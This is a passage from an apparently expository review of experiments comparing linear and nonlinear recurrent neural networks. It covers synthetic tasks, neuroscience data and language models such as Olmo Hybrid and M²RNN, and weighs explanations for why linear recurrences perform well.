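Brenner and Koppe found the same kind of slow accumulation in networks that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, and in networks that recognized ten spoken words. On these tasks, making a moderate number of units nonlinear improved performance slightly, but making all of them nonlinear removed some of that improvement. With a well-chosen number of nonlinear units, the networks reached 98.2 per cent accuracy on digits and 99.1 per cent on speech, about the same as an LSTM. Convolutional layers processed both kinds of input before the recurrence.

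### Copying, adding and following a rule

The number of nonlinear units mattered much more in three artificial tasks. These are the results for networks of 50 units:

| Task | No nonlinear units | 3 nonlinear units | 50 nonlinear units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (symbols correct) | 58% | 92% | 39% |
| Addition (mean squared error) | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Following a rule (answers correct) | about 50% | about 95% | about 95% |

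In the addition task, the network receives a stream of random numbers, two of which are marked, and must output the sum of those two. Brenner and Koppe prove that a linear network can't do this. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weight on a number can depend on when it arrived but not on whether it was marked. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167, and the linear networks did little better than that.

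One nonlinear unit is enough in principle. If x is the current number and m is 1 when that number is marked and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(x + m − 1) equals x for a marked number and 0 for an unmarked one. A linear unit can add up these values. The nonlinear unit in this solution responds only to the current input, so a linear recurrence with a nonlinear layer in front of it would also work.

The rule task begins with a cue that determines whether the network must report the sign of the sum of the later inputs or the opposite sign. This requires multiplying the cue by the sum, but a linear network with a linear readout can only add them. Two linear units could store the cue and the sum, and a nonlinear readout could then multiply them. Brenner and Koppe allow only a linear readout, so their experiments show that the computation needs a nonlinearity somewhere, but not that the nonlinearity must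 be in the recurrence.

The copying scores have a different explanation. The network receives eight symbols, each of one of four kinds, and must reproduce them in order after a 200-step wait. A linear network can do this with four rings of eight units, one ring for each kind of symbol. Each unit passes its content to the next, so symbols keep circulating in their rings. Every symbol must come out the same number of steps after it went in, so a readout from one fixed position in each ring gives the right sequence at recall. The score ignores outputs before recall. The rings hold only zeros and ones, so they also work if every unit replaces negative values with zero.

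The fully linear and fully nonlinear 50-unit networks were therefore large enough to copy perfectly, but they didn't learn to do so in training. Linear networks stayed between 40 and 70 per cent at every size and setting Brenner and Koppe tried. In fully nonlinear networks, the training error often jumped suddenly and the gradients stayed large. The gated networks also did poorly, with 54 per cent for the LSTM and 69 per cent for the GRU. The networks with three nonlinear units thus succeeded because they were easier to train, not because the task requires at least three.

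### Neural recordings and many tasks at once

Brenner and Koppe also trained networks to reproduce a rat's choices together with the activity of neurons in its auditory cortex. The rat heard a noise from the left or right and a high or low warble, and the current rule determined which of the two it should respond to. Linear networks made the right choice in about 87 per cent of trials. They answered "go" to every left or low sound, which is often correct under either rule. (The paper's main text puts linear networks at chance on this task, but its appendix gives the higher figure.)

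Adding nonlinear units improved both the networks' choices and their match to the neural activity. In networks with more than 99 per cent accuracy, 97 per cent of the trials with both sounds fell into regions that the network used under only one of the rules, compared with 32 per cent in unsuccessful networks. The nonlinear units had evidently learned to switch between two linear systems.

A linear network trained on eleven cognitive tasks together solved only two. Several of the tasks come in opposite pairs, such as responding in the direction of a remembered stimulus or away from it. A linear network can learn either task in a pair on its own, but it can't reverse its response when the task changes. Adding one nonlinear unit improved performance on nearly all the tasks, and the network used that same unit to distinguish the two tasks in several of the pairs.

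The best number of nonlinear units depended on the amount of training data. With 20 examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units did best. With 50 examples, networks with four to sixteen did best, and with 500, networks with all 64 units nonlinear did best. So when a sparsely nonlinear network does better, the reason may be that it learns more from few examples.

SCAN, the task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, needed the most nonlinear units. One network of 128 units encodes the command, and another starts from the resulting state and generates the actions. Fully linear pairs translated 20 to 30 per cent of the commands correctly. With 32 nonlinear units in each network, accuracy exceeded 99.9 per cent, and with all 128 nonlinear, it fell to about 96 per cent.

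Nearly all of the nonlinearity could go into the decoder. A linear encoder reached 99 per cent when the decoder had 64 nonlinear units, but with a linear decoder, no encoder exceeded 80 per cent. This fits the universality theorems, in which a linear recurrence stores the input and a nonlinear part computes the answer. But here the nonlinear part is also recurrent, because it has to produce a sequence.

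### Removing tanh from a deep network

Orvieto and colleagues had already found in 2023 that removing nonlinearity from the recurrence can raise accuracy. They started with ordinary recurrent layers in a six-layer network and changed one feature at a time until they arrived at the Linear Recurrent Unit. The first change was to make the recurrence linear. On four tasks from the Long Range Arena, the average accuracies over three runs, in per cent, were:

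| Recurrence | Images | ListOps | Text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 69.7 | 37.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| tanh | 69.9 | 43.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| Linear | 72.2 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

None of the three did better than chance on Pathfinder. Success there required later changes, including the exponential form of the eigenvalues.

The networks in the last row were still nonlinear because each recurrence fed into a feedforward network or a gated linear unit, which multiplies one linear function of its input by a sigmoid of another. These layers act on each time step separately. Orvieto and colleagues explain their effect in terms of frequencies. A time-invariant linear recurrence can strengthen or weaken a frequency in its input but can't create a new one, whereas a nonlinear layer can. For example, squaring cos(ωt) gives ½ + ½ cos(2ωt), which contains twice the original frequency. The next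 recurrence can then filter the new frequencies.

The tanh networks can approximate every network in the last row if their signals are small enough, as the small-signal argument shows, so their lower accuracy isn't due to a lack of expressive power. It must come from the solutions reached in training or from how well those solutions generalize to new data.

### Linear recurrence beside attention

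Language modeling is a harder test because text may involve both exact recall and changing states. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid to compare it with Olmo 3, a transformer that also has about 7 billion parameters. In three of every four layers, they replaced attention over a limited window of recent text with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also shrink its whole state at each step. The remaining layers kept full attention.

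Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's error on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. The hybrid also trained slightly faster in early tests, so needing fewer tokens reduced computation too.

After the first training stage, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than the comparison model in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 against 19.6). After a second stage on selected data, it scored higher in both mathematics (61.2 against 59.8) and code (32.9 against 32.1). RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts. Olmo Hybrid scored higher on it at about 64,000 tokens (76.9 against 70.9) when both models used the same method of extending the context, but lower at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8).

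Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, of up to about 1 billion parameters, including a purely recurrent design with only Gated DeltaNet layers and no attention. They used these models to estimate how many tokens each design needs to reach the same error. At 1 billion parameters, a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid, and the purely recurrent network needs more than either. At 70 billion, they project that the transformer would need 1.9 times as many as the hybrid and 1.7 times as many as the purely recurrent network, but this is far beyond the sizes they trained for the estimate.

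These results are strong evidence that linear recurrence is worth combining with attention. They don't show whether nonlinear recurrence would be even better, because none of the models uses it.

### Restoring nonlinearity with a larger state

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, make that comparison. Their layer keeps a matrix H as its state and updates it by

H_t = f_t H_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) tanh(H_{t−1} W + k_t v_tᵀ)

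where the gate f_t, the key k_t and the value v_t depend only on the input. The old state passes through tanh, so the recurrence is nonlinear. Each matrix has 64 rows and 16 columns, which means that a key and a value with 80 numbers between them write to 1,024 entries. In a model with 410 million parameters, a layer's state has 86,016 numbers, compared with 1,360 in an ordinary tanh layer in a model of about the same size.

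They also trained larger models, all on the same 100 billion tokens. Each has 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.1 billion are active for each token. The table gives their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In the last column, one layer in eight uses attention.

| Recurrent layers | Without attention | With some attention |
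|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 13.10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 13.51 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 13.00 |
| GRU | 14.80 | – |
| tanh network | 17.65 | – |

A transformer scored 14.94. Without attention, M²RNN fell between the two linear designs, although its state is only a third the size of Gated DeltaNet's. With attention, it had a small lead. On questions that require finding facts in a text, M²RNN without attention averaged 37.9 per cent, compared with 41.8 for Mamba-2 and 25.2 for the GRU. With attention, M²RNN reached 55.6 and Mamba-2 55.1.

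A few nonlinear layers gave most of the benefit. Replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer in the hybrid with an M²RNN layer lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07, and replacing five lowered it to 12.85. In the Mamba-2 hybrid, one M²RNN layer gave 13.01 and five gave 13.02. Differences of 0.1 may not be reliable, because two results for what appears to be the same smaller M²RNN model differ by 0.05.

The results on long texts were less consistent. On LongBench, a collection of summarizing, coding and other tasks, one M²RNN layer raised the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's average from 23.1 to 30.4 but lowered the Mamba-2 hybrid's from 18.8 to 13.1. With five M²RNN layers, both hybrids scored higher than they had with none.

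The slowdown depends on how many layers are nonlinear. A scan can't merge M²RNN's steps, and a model made only of these layers trained a third as fast on sequences of 16,384 tokens as on sequences of 1,024. A single M²RNN layer slowed the Gated DeltaNet hybrid by at most 6 per cent at 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. On sequences of 128,000 tokens split across eight processors, one such layer slowed the Mamba-2 hybrid by about 26 per cent. That test was a worst case, because the processors had no other work to do while they waited for one another.

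### Three explanations for the success of linear recurrences

Linear recurrences may do well because the tasks need nothing more, because other layers supply the nonlinearity the recurrence lacks, or because linear networks are easier to train. Each explanation can be true of different tasks, but the three lead to different predictions.

If a task needs only linear memory, making the recurrence nonlinear shouldn't help, even when the network has few other nonlinear parts. Sentiment classification passes this test, at least once a nonlinear encoder has processed each word. Addition and the rule task clearly fail it. For language, comparing Mamba-2 with Gated DeltaNet gives suggestive evidence. Because Gated DeltaNet mixes its units, it can follow changes that Mamba-2 can't, at least if its eigenvalues can be negative. Yet Mamba-2 had the lower perplexity in the larger models, both with and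 without attention. Average prediction error on ordinary text may therefore depend little on this ability, although rarer passages, such as computer code, could still require it.

If other layers supply the nonlinearity, a linear recurrence should fail once those layers become linear too, and a network with a more powerful recurrence should need fewer layers. Brenner and Koppe came close to testing the first prediction when they removed all activation functions from S4. The network still solved the addition task, with an error of about 0.001. They attribute this to its several layers, but a stack of linear layers still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and they proved that no such sum can solve the task. Some nonlinear step must therefore have remained. A likely candidate is the normalization between layers, which divides a signal by a measure of its own size.

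*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares transformers with and without a state that carries over from one token to the next, using about the same amount of computation per token. After training on about 1 billion tokens, a recurrent model with two layers matched the best non-recurrent one, which had sixteen. Recurrent models did best with two or four layers, while the others kept improving up to sixteen or thirty-two. So layers can partly replace recurrence in small language models. The experiment doesn't compare linear with nonlinear recurrence, but the result is consistent with the finding that a stack of linear recurrences can learn parity over a short sequence if it has enough layers.

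If the training explanation is right, nonlinear networks should do worse even on tasks they can represent. They did in the copying task and in Orvieto and colleagues' experiment. In the addition task and SCAN, Brenner and Koppe also found that errors on the training data closely tracked errors on new data, so overfitting didn't cause the poor runs. But networks with a few nonlinear units often trained better than networks with none, so linearity alone doesn't make training easy.

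Linear networks also take less time per training step. Danieli and colleagues largely removed this advantage with their parallel method. On sequences of 512 tokens, their modified GRU ran 2.6 times as fast as Mamba in the forward pass. At about 7 billion parameters, its perplexity was still higher than Mamba-2's (9.19 versus 8.62), though lower than a transformer's (9.55). Linear recurrences therefore did better in language models for reasons besides speed.

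Mishra and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the size of the state. In their smaller models, a plain tanh network had a perplexity of 33.5. A forget gate alone lowered it to 27.0, a matrix-valued state alone to 26.4, and the two together to 23.0. They conclude that the larger state matters most, although the gate alone lowered perplexity almost as much. When they varied only the size of the matrices and kept the number of parameters constant, larger states gave lower perplexity and better recall. Nonlinearity itself therefore probably did not hold back the older networks. Linear designs had larger states and better gates, and the scan made them efficient to train.

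These ablations don't show whether the tanh in M²RNN contributes anything, because they change the state and the gate but keep the tanh. A direct test would remove only the tanh, with some limit on W to keep the state from growing. The comparison with Gated DeltaNet doesn't answer the question either, because the language models appear to use its original eigenvalue range of 0 to 1. Olmo Hybrid's wider range makes a linear recurrence better at state tracking, so it might provide some of the same benefit without giving up the scan.
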